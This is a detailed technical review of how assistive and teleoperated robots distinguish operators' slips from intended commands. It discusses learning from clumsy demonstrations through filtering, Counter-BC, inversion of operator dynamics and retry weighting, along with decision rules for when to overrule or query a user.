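The noise estimates often come from people other than the user, or even from another kind of interface. For BRACE, the system that learns how much to help, Farhadi and colleagues built simulated users from 798 cursor movements by 23 people aged 19 to 34, who steered the cursor with brain signals recorded from the scalp. They argue that these movements share basic patterns with joystick movements, and found that the two were similarly smooth. That supports using the data for typical users, but a person with a strong tremor or frequent spasms may make quite different errors.

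Small movements can carry information too, so a robot that smooths them all away may miss a change of goal. To keep that information, the robot can divide the operator's motion into a steady drift towards a goal, small random fluctuations and sudden jumps, and treat an unusually large jump as a sign that the operator now wants something else. This assumes that people make jumps on purpose, which is wrong for someone with muscle spasms. Operators also make sudden jumps when there is only one object to reach for, so a jump is weak evidence of a new goal unless the movements after it also head somewhere new.

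### Help that does not depend on the intended command

Some recent systems avoid the problem by estimating whether a command is likely to fail, whatever the person meant. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, trained a program on 500 recordings of people doing tasks with two robot arms, labelled as successes or failures. The program scores each command by how likely it is to lead to success. When the score is low, motors in the operator's control arms resist the risky movement and gently guide the hand in a safer direction, but the operator can still push through the resistance.

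The tests involved real operator errors on ten known, real tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice, with 40 attempts at each task for each method. Operators succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts with this help, 360 with a similar system that gave force feedback but no learned guidance, and 309 with a virtual-reality system.

Resistance is a useful compromise between blocking a movement and correcting it. Someone whose hand has slipped will feel the resistance and can let the robot guide them back, while someone who meant the movement can push through it. But the training is designed to give low scores to actions unlike those in the recordings, so an unusual but sensible choice would meet resistance too. The method also needs controls that can push back, so it would not work with a breath switch.

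A robot can also reduce the number of exact commands it needs. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a user who steered a home robot with muscle signals and could name an object for the robot to line itself up with. Naming an object made completion times more consistent and saved the most time when the robot had to travel between rooms. When the user had a clear view and could correct the robot directly, manual control was sometimes just as fast. Over several sessions, the user learned to say "cup with lid" instead of "cup", which described the target better than any correction of their muscle signals could have.

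Even a perfectly recovered command may leave the goal uncertain. *I See What You Want* (2026) notes that the same action can serve different goals, so it tests separately whether a system recognises the current action and whether it recognises the purpose. At the kitchen table, a robot might correctly infer that the user meant to pick up the medicine bottle, but the user may only want to move it out of the way of the cup.

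## Do clumsy demonstrations spoil what a robot learns, and can they be filtered out?

An operator's slip affects one movement when a robot is assisting, but a robot that learns from a recording of that movement may repeat the slip every time it does the task. The damage depends on the kind of error and on how the robot turns recordings into a policy for choosing actions.

### What averaging removes

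In its simplest form, behaviour cloning chooses the action with the smallest total squared difference from the actions people demonstrated in the same situation, which is the average of those actions. As with the cups placed near a coaster, averaging reduces independent noise but not a constant bias. After n demonstrations, noise with a standard deviation of σ typically shifts the average by only σ ÷ √n. If a shaky hand adds sideways noise of 4 centimetres per second, the typical error falls to 0.8 centimetres per second after 25 demonstrations and 0.4 after 100. But if the joystick also pulls to the right at 1 centimetre per second, the robot will learn to drift right at that speed.

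Averaging can also fail when the demonstrations are good. If half the operators steer left around a medicine bottle and half steer right, the average command sends the robot straight into the bottle.

### Errors that last

The noise may not average out if it lasts for several time steps. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) points out that such noise creates false links between situations and actions. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, gives the example of a pilot flying a quadcopter in a steady wind. A robot that learns from recordings of the flight will probably copy the pilot's deviations and fly badly in other weather.

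Slips of the hand that persist from one step to the next can have a similar effect. Suppose an operator corrects half of the arm's sideways deviation at each step, but 80 per cent of any accidental push carries over to the next step. When the arm is too far right, the hand has usually been pushing it right and is probably still doing so, which hides much of the correction in the recording. Even with unlimited data, a robot that predicts commands from the arm's position would learn to correct only 7 per cent of the deviation at each step. If the pushes were independent from one step to the next, it would learn the true 50 per cent.

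Swamy and colleagues use a technique from economics that separates the operator's policy from the noise by using earlier states of the robot. In simulated control tasks, the method compared favourably with behaviour cloning.

### Policies that copy the noise

Many newer policies represent the whole range of demonstrated actions and choose from it. A diffusion policy, for instance, starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a plausible sequence of actions. Such policies can learn several strategies without averaging them, according to *Physical AI* (2026), so a robot can pass the bottle on either side.

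But they can also learn the errors. *ACG* (2025) reports that they often memorise the pauses, jerks and jitter in human demonstrations. Suppose 90 demonstrations go straight and ten jerk to the right at 10 centimetres per second. A policy that averages them will always drift right at 1 centimetre per second, while a policy that reproduces the whole range will go straight nine times in ten and jerk right the rest of the time. If there is a glass on the right, the averaging policy may be safer, even though it copies the demonstrations less faithfully.

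### Learning from operators of mixed skill

Much of the research on mixed-quality data uses recordings from robomimic, which Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six people (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) each gave 50 demonstrations per task by steering a simulated arm. They made real errors, but every demonstration in this dataset eventually succeeded.

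The researchers compared plain behaviour cloning with a version that also remembers recent events. For a task in which the robot places a square nut on a rod, the success rates were:

| Training data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations by inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 by experienced operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 by experienced and 100 by inexperienced operators | 46.7% | 73.3% |
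| 100 by experienced and 100 by adequate operators | 56.7% | 74.0% |

Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations made plain cloning worse but improved the version with memory almost as much as the adequate operators' demonstrations did. The policy's design therefore affects whether clumsy demonstrations are harmful.

Demonstrations by complete beginners did more damage. *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024) presented Layman V1.0, a data set of 1,200 demonstrations involving 15 people with no experience of robots. The beginners steered simulated and real robot arms by turning and tilting a phone. Some struggled but completed the task, while others failed. For comparison, the data set also includes deliberate failures, mostly by an expert, such as picking up a spoon efficiently and throwing it on the table.

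Sojib and Begum replaced a fifth of a set of expert demonstrations with one kind of faulty demonstration, then trained a policy with memory:

| Task | Expert only | Struggled but succeeded | Failed by accident | Failed on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 99% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Move a can | 69% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Place a nut on a rod | 57% | 25% | 23% | 45% |
| Close a real drawer | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
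| Move a real spoon to a cup | 100% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Demonstrations that eventually succeeded were about as harmful as accidental failures, so a filter that checks only the outcome would miss much of the problem. Some of the drop in performance may come from having fewer expert demonstrations, but that can't easily explain the near-total failures on the real robot, where four-fifths of the expert data remained.

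### Scoring demonstrations by agreement

To find the bad demonstrations, Sojib and Begum trained a policy while giving each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The method looks for the policy and weights that minimise

Σ [weight of demonstration × average squared difference between its actions and the policy's]

The weights must add up to roughly the number of demonstrations the designer expects to be good. Otherwise the method could reduce the total to zero by rejecting everything. Another term penalises unusual paths. Demonstrations that disagree with the rest lose weight, and the robot discards them before it trains its final policy.

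In the can task, this method missed two of 30 demonstrations in which people had struggled, four of 30 accidental failures and 13 of 30 deliberate ones. The deliberate failures were harder to find because the expert moved efficiently towards the wrong goal. Filtering out accidental failures raised the robot's success rate from 23 to 52 per cent on the nut task and from 20 to 100 per cent on the spoon task.

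This was a favourable test, since most of the good demonstrations came from experts and the accidental failures came from beginners. The method may have partly detected differences in style. In a home, a user with a tremor may give every demonstration, so there would be no majority of steady demonstrations for comparison.

Agreement among demonstrations also doesn't show that their goal is right. Suppose someone wrongly believes that a medicine belongs in the fridge and puts it there smoothly 50 times. Those demonstrations agree, so the method would keep them. If a visitor then put the medicine in the correct cupboard, the method might reject that demonstration because it differs from the rest. It could also reject a good route around the bottle because most people went the other way.

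### Does a smoothness score measure smoothness?

Skilled people tend to move smoothly, so some designers discard jerky demonstrations. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) break the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast fluctuations, add up their power, and treat a low total as a sign of good quality.

To test the idea, researchers had five older adults at a retirement facility steer a robot arm to open a microwave. Each person gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which were used to further train π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy. The average success rate was 15 per cent with all the demonstrations and 38 per cent after the researchers removed the two-fifths with the worst scores. Filtering improved the results for all five people, although for two of them it added only one success in 20 attempts.

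However, the score does not measure smoothness. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, show that adding the power at every frequency gives

score = T² × average squared distance of the hand from the origin

where T is the number of samples in the recording. Shuffling the positions into a random order would make the path wildly jerky but leave the score unchanged. A recording that lasts twice as long, at similar positions, gets a score four times as high. On robomimic's nut task, the score ranked demonstrations almost exactly by duration, and keeping the better half by either measure selected the same 150 recordings.

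Duration may still be useful, because people who struggle take longer. The robots that learned from older adults may have improved because the filter removed the slowest attempts. But the experiment did not include a comparison with random subsets of the same size, so it does not show how much the choice of demonstrations mattered.

Other smoothness scores have a similar problem. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested spectral arc length, which measures how complicated the frequency pattern of the hand's speed is. In robomimic's can task, it ranked an experienced operator's demonstration above an inexperienced operator's in 95 per cent of pairs, but duration alone did so in 96 per cent. Among recordings of similar duration, the figure for spectral arc length fell to 63 per cent, while the figure for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 90 per cent. Only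 seven of the 40 recordings in that comparison came from inexperienced operators, but the nut task gave a similar pattern. Path length has a related weakness because slower operators usually also move the arm further.

### Smooth failures

Bassi also controlled for duration by using 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the can task, all 150 steps long, of which only 18 per cent succeeded. Spectral arc length was slightly worse than guessing at telling successes from failures. A score that measures how far a movement strays from a smoothed copy of itself did even worse. Given one success and one failure, it ranked the success higher in only 38 per cent of pairs.

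In the failed attempt that Bassi examined, the arm hovered while its gripper opened and closed, so it stayed close to the smooth copy. In a successful attempt, the arm had to make a large movement down to the can. Jerk was more informative because the small hovering movements were abrupt and the large movement was gradual.

Bassi then kept half of the attempts according to each score and trained new policies on them. With a simple cloning method, policies succeeded 24 per cent of the time when trained on the half selected by the smooth-copy score, 36 per cent when trained on a random half, and 89 per cent when trained only on the successful attempts. Selecting for low jerk made no clear difference with this method but raised success from 12 to 21 per cent with a diffusion policy, so a score that helps one policy may do little for another.

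Muscle synergies, the patterns in which muscles and joints move together, offer another possible sign of skill. In *SynIL*, Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the robot rather than of muscles. They divided these into short segments and measured how well a few patterns could describe the changes in the robot's state and commands together. They added a small reward for variation, because a robot that did nothing would otherwise score well. Their method keeps every demonstration but gives more weight to the actions that its estimated rewards favour.

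On robomimic's mixed-skill recordings, it succeeded in 94.0 per cent of can trials and 49.3 per cent of nut trials, compared with 56.7 and 24.0 per cent for plain cloning. But Mandlekar and colleagues had reached 100 and 78 per cent in 2021 by adding memory to cloning, although they reported the best result from each training run. Much of the gain over plain cloning may therefore be possible without a quality score. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that repeated failures can be well coordinated and that successful recoveries can look complicated.

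### An audit with planted errors

In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested seven scores on errors of known type and location. A scripted controller in a simple simulator picked up an object and carried it to a goal, and Bedi then spoiled 40 per cent of the recordings. The errors were therefore artificial and did not involve any person's intention.

In one experiment, the defects were mostly subtle. Bedi added shaky noise or a tremor to some recordings, cut others off about halfway, and inserted a detour into the rest. In a second experiment, the gripper opened while the arm was carrying the object.

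Five scores used only the commands, measuring smoothness, variability, length, how unusual the commands were, or a combination of features. The other two also used the robot's path, comparing each recording with its nearest neighbours or with the group's overall behaviour. In the table, "detection" is how often a score ranked a clean recording above a spoiled one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. "Success" is how often the trained policy completed the task. A dash means the figure does not apply or Bedi does not report it.

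| Score used to filter | Subtle defects: detection | Subtle defects: success | Early release: detection | Early release: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Unusual commands | 97% | 71.3% | 54% | 35.3% |
| Smoothness | 48% | 70.0% | 24% | 27.3% |
| Length | 63% | 56.7% | 50% | 38.7% |
| Combined command features | 0% | 56.0% | 29% | 32.0% |
| Variability | 0% | 41.3% | 47% | 30.7% |
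| Nearest neighbours | 87% | – | 86% | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the group | 53% | – | 76% | 37.3% |
| Perfect filter | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |

The score that best detected subtle defects was barely better than guessing when the gripper opened early. The smoothness score usually rated recordings with early releases as better than clean ones. Only the two scores that used the path detected early releases well, and only the nearest-neighbour score clearly improved the policy.

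Bedi attributes the difference to averaging. Small wobbles cancel out over many demonstrations, but opening the gripper is a wrong action in a particular place, so it does not cancel. Averaging is only part of the explanation, since the unfiltered policy still lost 17 percentage points to the subtle defects. These included shaky noise that lasted several steps, as well as shortened recordings and detours, which are not wobbles.

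The success rates are also uncertain because Bedi trained each policy only three times. The smoothness score was no better than guessing at finding subtle defects, yet the policy trained on the demonstrations it selected did almost as well as the policy trained on the perfect filter's selection. That could easily be luck, since results for some filters varied by about 20 points between runs.

In a later experiment with a more realistic simulator, reported in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) planted early releases in 64 of 80 recordings. A score based on when the gripper opened was the best detector, with a detection figure of 80 per cent, but the resulting policy succeeded only 13 per cent of the time. Another score, which compared each path with a set of clean examples, had a detection figure of only 64 per cent, yet its policy succeeded 90 per cent of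 the time.

Only 16 of the 80 recordings were clean, and these filters kept 60, so even a perfect ranking would have left 44 early releases in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that it matters which bad demonstrations remain, but it gives little evidence about what happens when a filter removes most of them.

### Is filtering better than keeping everything?

Xu and colleagues compared filtering robomimic's 300 mixed-skill demonstrations with selecting some at random and with using them all. On the nut task, a diffusion policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time. Training on half of them gave 70.7 per cent when the half was random, 76.5 per cent when it was the shortest demonstrations, and 77.6 per cent when it was those with the least jerk. Filtering by length or jerk therefore worked better than random selection, but no better than using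 all the data.

Some filters made the learned policy worse. One that favoured varied movements kept 75 demonstrations, of which 51 came from the least skilled operators and two from the most skilled. The policy trained on them succeeded 41.7 per cent of the time, while policies trained on three random sets of 75 succeeded between 59.8 and 62.5 per cent of the time.

No filter significantly beat using all the data, though the experiments could not rule out a useful gain. The way researchers measure success can also make a filter appear to help. When Xu and colleagues reported the best result seen during training, with 50 attempts per evaluation, keeping only the shortest three-quarters of the demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent. When they tested the final policies on 200 attempts, success was 80.5 per cent with all the data and 79.5 per cent with the filter. Choosing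 the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate success, but the researchers also changed the starting conditions between the two tests, which may explain some of the difference.

Filtering may help more when the demonstrations are worse. On a newer set of demonstrations by 15 non-experts, Sojib and colleagues raised success on the can task from 31 to 86 per cent by keeping only the half that their score ranked higher. These demonstrations are longer and contain more trial and error than robomimic's, and Xu and colleagues did not test on them.

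A more direct approach is to estimate how each demonstration affects the trained policy, as *Quality over Quantity* (2026) does. This could keep an odd-looking demonstration that helps and remove a smooth one that does harm. But the estimates can require a lot of computation and be unstable. When Xu and colleagues tested one such method, CUPID, it needed 36 hours of processor time to rank the demonstrations for the nut task, and its rankings based on three separately trained policies agreed only weakly.

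All these filters act after people have finished recording. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) argues for giving operators feedback while they are collecting data, so they can improve their next demonstration.

### Slips that teach recovery

A robot trained only on perfect demonstrations may not have learned how to recover when its own small error takes it somewhere new. It may then make a larger error and move even further from the situations in the demonstrations. If a person slips during a demonstration and then brings the arm back on course, the robot can learn from that correction.

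Suppose that in one demonstration out of 100, the operator slips to the right and then steers back. Where the slip began, the other 99 demonstrations show the correct command, so a policy that averages them all barely changes. Further to the right, the operator's correction may be the only example, so the robot learns much more from the recovery than from the slip. The benefit is smaller if the operator's hand keeps pushing to the right for several steps, because the robot then also has examples of moving further off course.

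Researchers have tried to supply more examples of recovery. DAgger, an older method, runs the robot's own policy and has an expert give the right action for the situations it reaches. *RaC* (2025) has people demonstrate recovery as a skill, and reports that adding these demonstrations made robots more robust. *PGDG* (2026) uses a physics simulation to generate recoveries around a demonstration. *EgoRecovery* (2026) records people using their own hands to recover from staged failures, which produced over ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as steering a robot.

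Filters can easily throw this information away. In an artificial example by Bassi, an arm lifted, moved sideways and came down again to correct its approach before grasping an object. That movement scored worse on both jerk and the smooth-copy score than two versions without a correction. A filter based on duration would also tend to remove recoveries, because they take time.

But designers shouldn't necessarily keep every struggle. In Sojib and Begum's experiments, people who struggled also recovered, yet their demonstrations badly damaged the policies. These demonstrations often wandered through places unrelated to the task, while a staged recovery starts from a chosen failure and is meant to lead back to the task.

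The robot could instead remove the slip and keep the recovery. Some systems score individual moments of a demonstration. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* describes one, SCIZOR, as removing moments that show little progress or repeat others. But to cut in the right place, the robot must tell a slip from a detour or a change of mind. Methods that reinterpret a demonstration instead of discarding it must make the same distinction.

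## Can a robot learn what the demonstrator meant?

A filter can only keep or remove what people recorded. If every demonstration is a little clumsy, the command the robot should learn might not be in any of them. Some methods therefore change the recordings, or change how much each part counts, to get closer to what the person meant.

### One policy behind many errors

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) assume that all demonstrations are attempts to convey "a single, consistent policy", and that clumsiness makes this policy look more complicated than it is. They describe each recorded action as the intended action plus an error, which can follow any pattern and differ from one situation to another.

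Ordinary behaviour cloning trains the robot as if these errors were zero. Their method, Counter-BC, draws a circle of radius Δ around each recorded action and treats every action inside it as one the person might have meant. If someone playing air hockey hits the puck off-centre, for example, the circle may include the push that would have hit it squarely. The robot then looks for the policy with the lowest total of

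loss = entropy of the policy inside the circle − log(share of the policy's probability inside the circle)

The first term favours a policy that commits to one action, and the second penalises a policy that puts its probability outside the circle.

In any one situation, all definite actions inside the circle score equally well. The neural network determines which one the robot learns, and it tends to give similar outputs in similar situations. Suppose someone pushes the joystick right at 5, 9 and 4 centimetres per second at three neighbouring points. With a radius of 3, the circles cover speeds of 2 to 8, 6 to 12, and 1 to 7. A steady push of 6.5 falls within all three, so the robot can learn that speed instead of copying the surge at the middle point.

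The radius determines how freely the robot can reinterpret people's actions. At zero, Counter-BC is the same as behaviour cloning. If the radius is large enough to include every possible action, any definite policy gets a perfect score, including one that ignores the demonstrations. For actions scaled to a standard size of 1, Sagheb and Losey recommend a radius of about 0.2 for skilled teachers and up to 0.5 for beginners. They used 0.4 in most of their tests.

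### Tests of Counter-BC

Twenty university students demonstrated three simulated tasks: crossing an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a racing car. Their errors were real and the tasks were known, but nobody recorded which commands they had meant to give. The researchers also used robomimic's mixed-skill recordings of people moving a can, and generated artificial demonstrations by adding errors to known correct actions. Counter-BC improved average performance over each of four alternatives:

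| Alternative | Intersection | Pole | Racing | Can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 10% | 39% | 2,370% | 21% |
| Cloning with memory | 8% | 51% | 276% | 15% |
| Cloning that favours common actions | 9% | 38% | 563% | 11% |
| Cloning weighted by estimated skill | 144% | 129% | 1,179% | 13% |

These are relative gains, so the huge racing figures probably mean that the other policies hardly got the car moving.

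The advantage grew as the researchers added more noise, and disappeared when there was none. When the artificial teacher was usually perfect but occasionally made a random error, the method that favours common actions sometimes did better than Counter-BC, because the most common action was the correct one. Such a teacher resembles a person who steers well but sometimes presses the wrong button, so Counter-BC may suit operators with unsteady hands better than those who have occasional lapses.

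The same 20 people then used a joystick to play air hockey with a real robot arm for two minutes each. Sagheb and Losey trained policies on samples of 10 to 160 seconds from the pooled data, repeating this 50 times for each method. Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often, and took less time per hit, than those trained with plain cloning or two of the other alternatives.

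These results show that the robots performed better, which doesn't necessarily mean they recovered what people meant. A smoother policy could beat its demonstrators at air hockey even if it differed from what any of them intended.

### When there is more than one policy

Counter-BC cannot remove a constant bias, such as a joystick's pull to the right, because a policy that includes the pull is just as consistent as one that does not.

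The method also works less well when a task has several good solutions. If some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, Sagheb and Losey expect the robot to settle on one side, but their formula does not guarantee this. The policies in their experiments represented actions as a single bell curve. A curve centred on the right-hand route puts almost no probability inside the left-hand circles, which incurs a large penalty. A wide curve centred between the routes can therefore score better, even though its average command would steer the robot into the obstacle.

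Demonstrators with different goals are a more serious problem. If one person demonstrates putting a cup on the shelf and another demonstrates putting it in the sink, there is no single policy to recover. Sagheb and Losey expect Counter-BC to learn one task and not the other. They suggest sorting the demonstrations by intent first, but that requires someone to know the intent already.

### Undoing the operator's reactions

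An older approach deals with consistent errors by measuring them. Warrier (2018), in *Inferring human intent in novice human-in-the-loop control tasks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, defined intent as the path the operator was trying to make the robot follow. People react late and cannot keep up with fast changes, so the robot's motion is a delayed and distorted version of that path. Warrier modelled the distortion and reversed it:

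recorded motion = G × intended path

estimated path = recorded motion ÷ Ĝ

G describes how the operator and robot together change the size and timing of a movement at each frequency, and Ĝ is the designer's estimate of G.

Suppose a target swings from side to side once every two seconds and the operator moves the arm to follow it, but the arm's swings are only 80 per cent as large and lag by 0.3 seconds. The inverse model enlarges the recorded swings by a quarter and shifts them 0.3 seconds earlier.

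The correction can help even if the model is slightly wrong. In this example, the gap between arm and target reaches 84 per cent of the target's maximum distance from the centre. If the designer underestimates the delay as 0.2 seconds, the correction still reduces the gap to 31 per cent. But applying the original correction to an expert who followed the target perfectly would create a gap of 105 per cent.

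Warrier derived the exact condition under which the estimated path is closer to the intended one than the recorded motion is:

|1 − G ÷ Ĝ| < |1 − G|

The designer does not know G exactly, so Warrier's method also estimates the uncertainty in the model. It uses the inverse model at frequencies where the uncertainty is small enough to meet this condition, and the recorded motion at other frequencies.

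In another version, the operator repeats the same movement. After each attempt, the machine uses the operator's input to improve its command, so the operator has less to correct next time. Warrier proved that this process converges on the intended path if the model's timing error is less than a quarter of a cycle at every frequency and the machine learns in small enough steps. Noise limits how closely the result can match the intended path.

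Nine people tested the repeated version by moving a hand in front of a camera to make a simulated system follow a target. Their errors were real, and the experimenters knew the target's path, but the machine was not given it. For a slow target, the largest error averaged 10 per cent of the target's range when people worked alone and 3 per cent when the machine later repeated the movement by itself. For a faster target, the figure fell from 18 to 7 per cent. Published average values for human reactions worked about as well as models fitted to each person.

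In a test without repeated learning, eight people steered a real robot arm along a path shown in a headset. Warrier fitted a model to each person's movements on training paths, then used it to infer a new path. When participants could see one second ahead, the largest error in the inferred path was, on average, about 32 per cent smaller than in the recorded motion.

The model needs training movements similar to the new task. It also works better on recordings than during live control, because accurate inversion required roughly two to four seconds of later motion, and operators could tolerate a delay of only about half a second.

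Inversion does not remove random errors and can make them worse. If an operator's movements shrink to a fifth of their intended size at some frequency, the inverse model multiplies everything at that frequency by five, including tremor. Inversion also does not correct mistaken intent. If the operator moves toward the wrong bottle, it only makes the robot's path to that bottle more accurate.

### Learning from second attempts

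People often reveal an error by trying again. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these retries to find the harmful parts of a demonstration while keeping the recovery. Its method, ReTVL, needs an annotator to mark only the moment when each correction begins, which is easier to identify than when the error began.

The researchers train a model to estimate progress from 0 to 1, using recent camera images and the task instruction. They assume that progress rises steadily over a successful demonstration, except around retries. There, the model learns from pairs of moments to give a higher value to moments well before or after the retry than to moments close to it, so the estimate falls as the error develops and rises during the recovery. Pairs closer to the retry count more in training because the boundaries of an error are uncertain.

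The robot then learns by behaviour cloning, but each short piece of a demonstration gets a weight based on how much it raises the estimated value. The weight is about 0.5 for an average increase, 0 for an increase two standard deviations below average, and 1 for an increase two above.

Qin and colleagues tested the policies on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task. They compared their method with plain cloning and with a similar weighting method that learned only from overall progress:

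| Task | Plain cloning | Progress weighting | Retry weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

The differences on individual tasks are uncertain because there were so few attempts, but all four are in the same direction. Separate recordings in which annotators had marked the bad actions also provide direct evidence that the method found the errors. It gave those actions an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 under progress weighting.

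Both the marks and the way the model used them mattered. When the researchers compared pairs of moments, the model gave a higher value to the moment before the error in 74 per cent of comparisons. This fell to 49 per cent when they instead lowered the progress targets around retries.

### Slip or revised choice?

A retry does not show whether the first attempt was a slip or a choice the person later changed. Someone who closes the gripper beside a cup and tries again may have moved badly or misjudged where the cup was. If the task is just to pick up that cup, the robot can give the failed attempt less weight in either case.

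The distinction between a failed movement and a new choice matters when the first attempt was also acceptable. Suppose a user reaches for a blue cup, stops, and takes an identical red one. If an annotator marks the switch as a retry, the robot learns that moving towards the blue cup was an error, though the user may only have changed their mind. Returning to the same object suggests a failed movement, and going to another suggests a new choice, but neither is conclusive.

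Retries also reveal only the errors people notice and try to fix. A person who confidently puts medicine in the wrong cupboard will not try again, so the model will treat the demonstration as a success. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold for exploratory retries or corrections that fail.

### Nine overshoots and one careful stop

In a hypothetical experiment, ten people demonstrate how to bring a robot's gripper to a cup. Nine aim for the cup, overshoot by 3 centimetres and back up. The tenth has a full cup and, to avoid a spill, deliberately stops 4 centimetres short, pauses, and closes in slowly. The robot records the positions of the gripper and cup but not how full the cup is. For simplicity, the comparison uses only the point where the first, fast part of each movement ends.

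| Method | Where the robot learns to stop | What happens to the careful stop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 2.3 cm past the cup | Lost in the average |
| Counter-BC, radius 2 cm | About 1 cm past | Treated as an error |
| Counter-BC, radius 4 cm | Between the cup and 1 cm short | Treated as an error |
| Inversion, then plain cloning | 0.4 cm short | Recovered, then lost in the average |
| Retry weighting | Probably near the cup | Kept, but with little influence |

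With a radius of 4 centimetres, Counter-BC stops the robot in a good place for an ordinary cup, but partly by luck. The nine overshoots alone would allow it to stop anywhere from 1 centimetre short of the cup to 7 centimetres past it. The tenth demonstration, the careful stop, narrows this range because the method treats it as a clumsy attempt at the same movement.

Inversion is the best way to recover what the tenth person meant, provided the designer tests each person on known targets. If the nine also overshoot by 3 centimetres in the test, the model moves their stopping points back to the cup. If the tenth person is accurate in the test, the model leaves their stop 4 centimetres short of the cup. If the designer instead corrects everyone with a model based on the nine, it moves the tenth person's stop to 7 centimetres short.

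Retry weighting reduces the influence of the overshoots and keeps the movements back to the cup. It does not reject the tenth demonstration, but the pause probably gets a below-average weight because it brings little visible progress. If an annotator mistakes the slow approach for a second attempt, the method will also suppress the careful stop.

None of these methods preserves the tenth person's purpose in the final policy, because the robot cannot see what made that cup different. If it could see how full the cup was, cloning after inversion could teach it to stop 4 centimetres short of full cups. Retry weighting could do the same, if no annotator had marked the careful stop as an error. Counter-BC with a radius of 2 centimetres might shorten the gap to 2 centimetres, because that is the point within the radius closest to what the robot does with other cups.

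A robot that copies the 4-centimetre gap may not have learned to avoid spills. It might leave the same gap in front of a full cup with a lid, or rush towards a full bowl. *The Imitator Game* (2026) tests whether robots can watch a video of a person doing a task, then achieve the same purpose with whatever objects are available. Without further training, every model tested succeeded less than 13 per cent of the time on unfamiliar tasks. Models that had already learned from the project's large collection of paired human and robot demonstrations improved greatly after training on just ten more pairs.

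## What goes wrong when the two are confused?

If a robot learns the wrong thing from a demonstration, engineers have a chance to notice before anyone relies on it. There is less time to catch the mistake when a robot misreads someone it is assisting, because the arm is already moving.

At the kitchen table, the robot may mistake a slip for a goal and help a jerking hand reach the medicine bottle. It may also treat a deliberate reach for the bottle as a slip, and steer back to the cup when the user wants a tablet that is due. Even if it reads both the command and the goal correctly, it may help someone who has forgotten taking this morning's tablet to take a second dose.

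The more a robot trusts its operator's commands, the fewer deliberate ones it will overrule, but the more slips it will act on. Song and colleagues call this the action-noise dilemma.

### When should a robot overrule a command?

The robot should overrule a command only if

P(slip) × cost of obeying a slip > P(deliberate) × cost of overruling a deliberate command

The two probabilities add up to one, so the robot needs to be at least this sure of a slip:

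cost of overruling ÷ (cost of overruling + cost of obeying a slip)

The costs in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on what the command would do:

| Command | Cost of obeying a slip | Cost of overruling a deliberate command | How sure of a slip the robot must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move across an empty table | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Move towards a full glass | 20 | 4 | 17% |
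| Stop | 1 | 100 | 99% |

A robot that uses a single threshold for every command cannot follow this rule. In the breath-switch example, a threshold of 0.5 bits let the robot intervene only when it was at least 89 per cent sure that a command was a slip. That level is right if overruling a deliberate command does about eight times as much harm as obeying a slip. The robot should need less certainty to intervene when the arm is about to hit a full glass, and more when the user is trying to stop the arm.

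The harm from confusing the two also depends on the user. The robot should be more reluctant to overrule someone who would have to repeat a hard puff into a sip-and-puff device than someone who would only have to push a joystick again, even if both slip equally often.

Asking is often better than either obeying or overruling. Suppose either kind of error is ten times as bad as the interruption of asking a question, and asking always gets the right answer. The robot should then ask whenever the probability of a slip is between 10 and 90 per cent. *From Proposal to Execution* (2026) models a similar arrangement, in which the robot proposes an action and the person accepts or rejects it. If the person rejects it, they take control, and the robot does not look for a better proposal.

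Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, derive a related rule under which a person takes over from a robot when the benefits of intervention outweigh its drawbacks, allowing for how likely the person is to intervene. In a task of holding a quadcopter at the right altitude, switching control by this rule performed better than leaving either the person or the automation in charge throughout. For an assistive arm, designers would need to measure the likelihood of intervening carefully, because a user who rarely takes over may be content with the help or may find the button hard to press.

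### How often would it overrule the wrong command?

Suppose 5 per cent of a user's commands are slips, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the deliberate commands. Out of 1,000 commands, the detector flags 45 of the 50 slips and 47 or 48 of the 950 deliberate commands. If the robot overrides every flagged command, about half of the commands it overrides will be ones the user meant.

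The result depends heavily on how often the user slips:

| Share of commands that are slips | Slips overruled per 1,000 commands | Deliberate commands overruled per 1,000 | Share of interventions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
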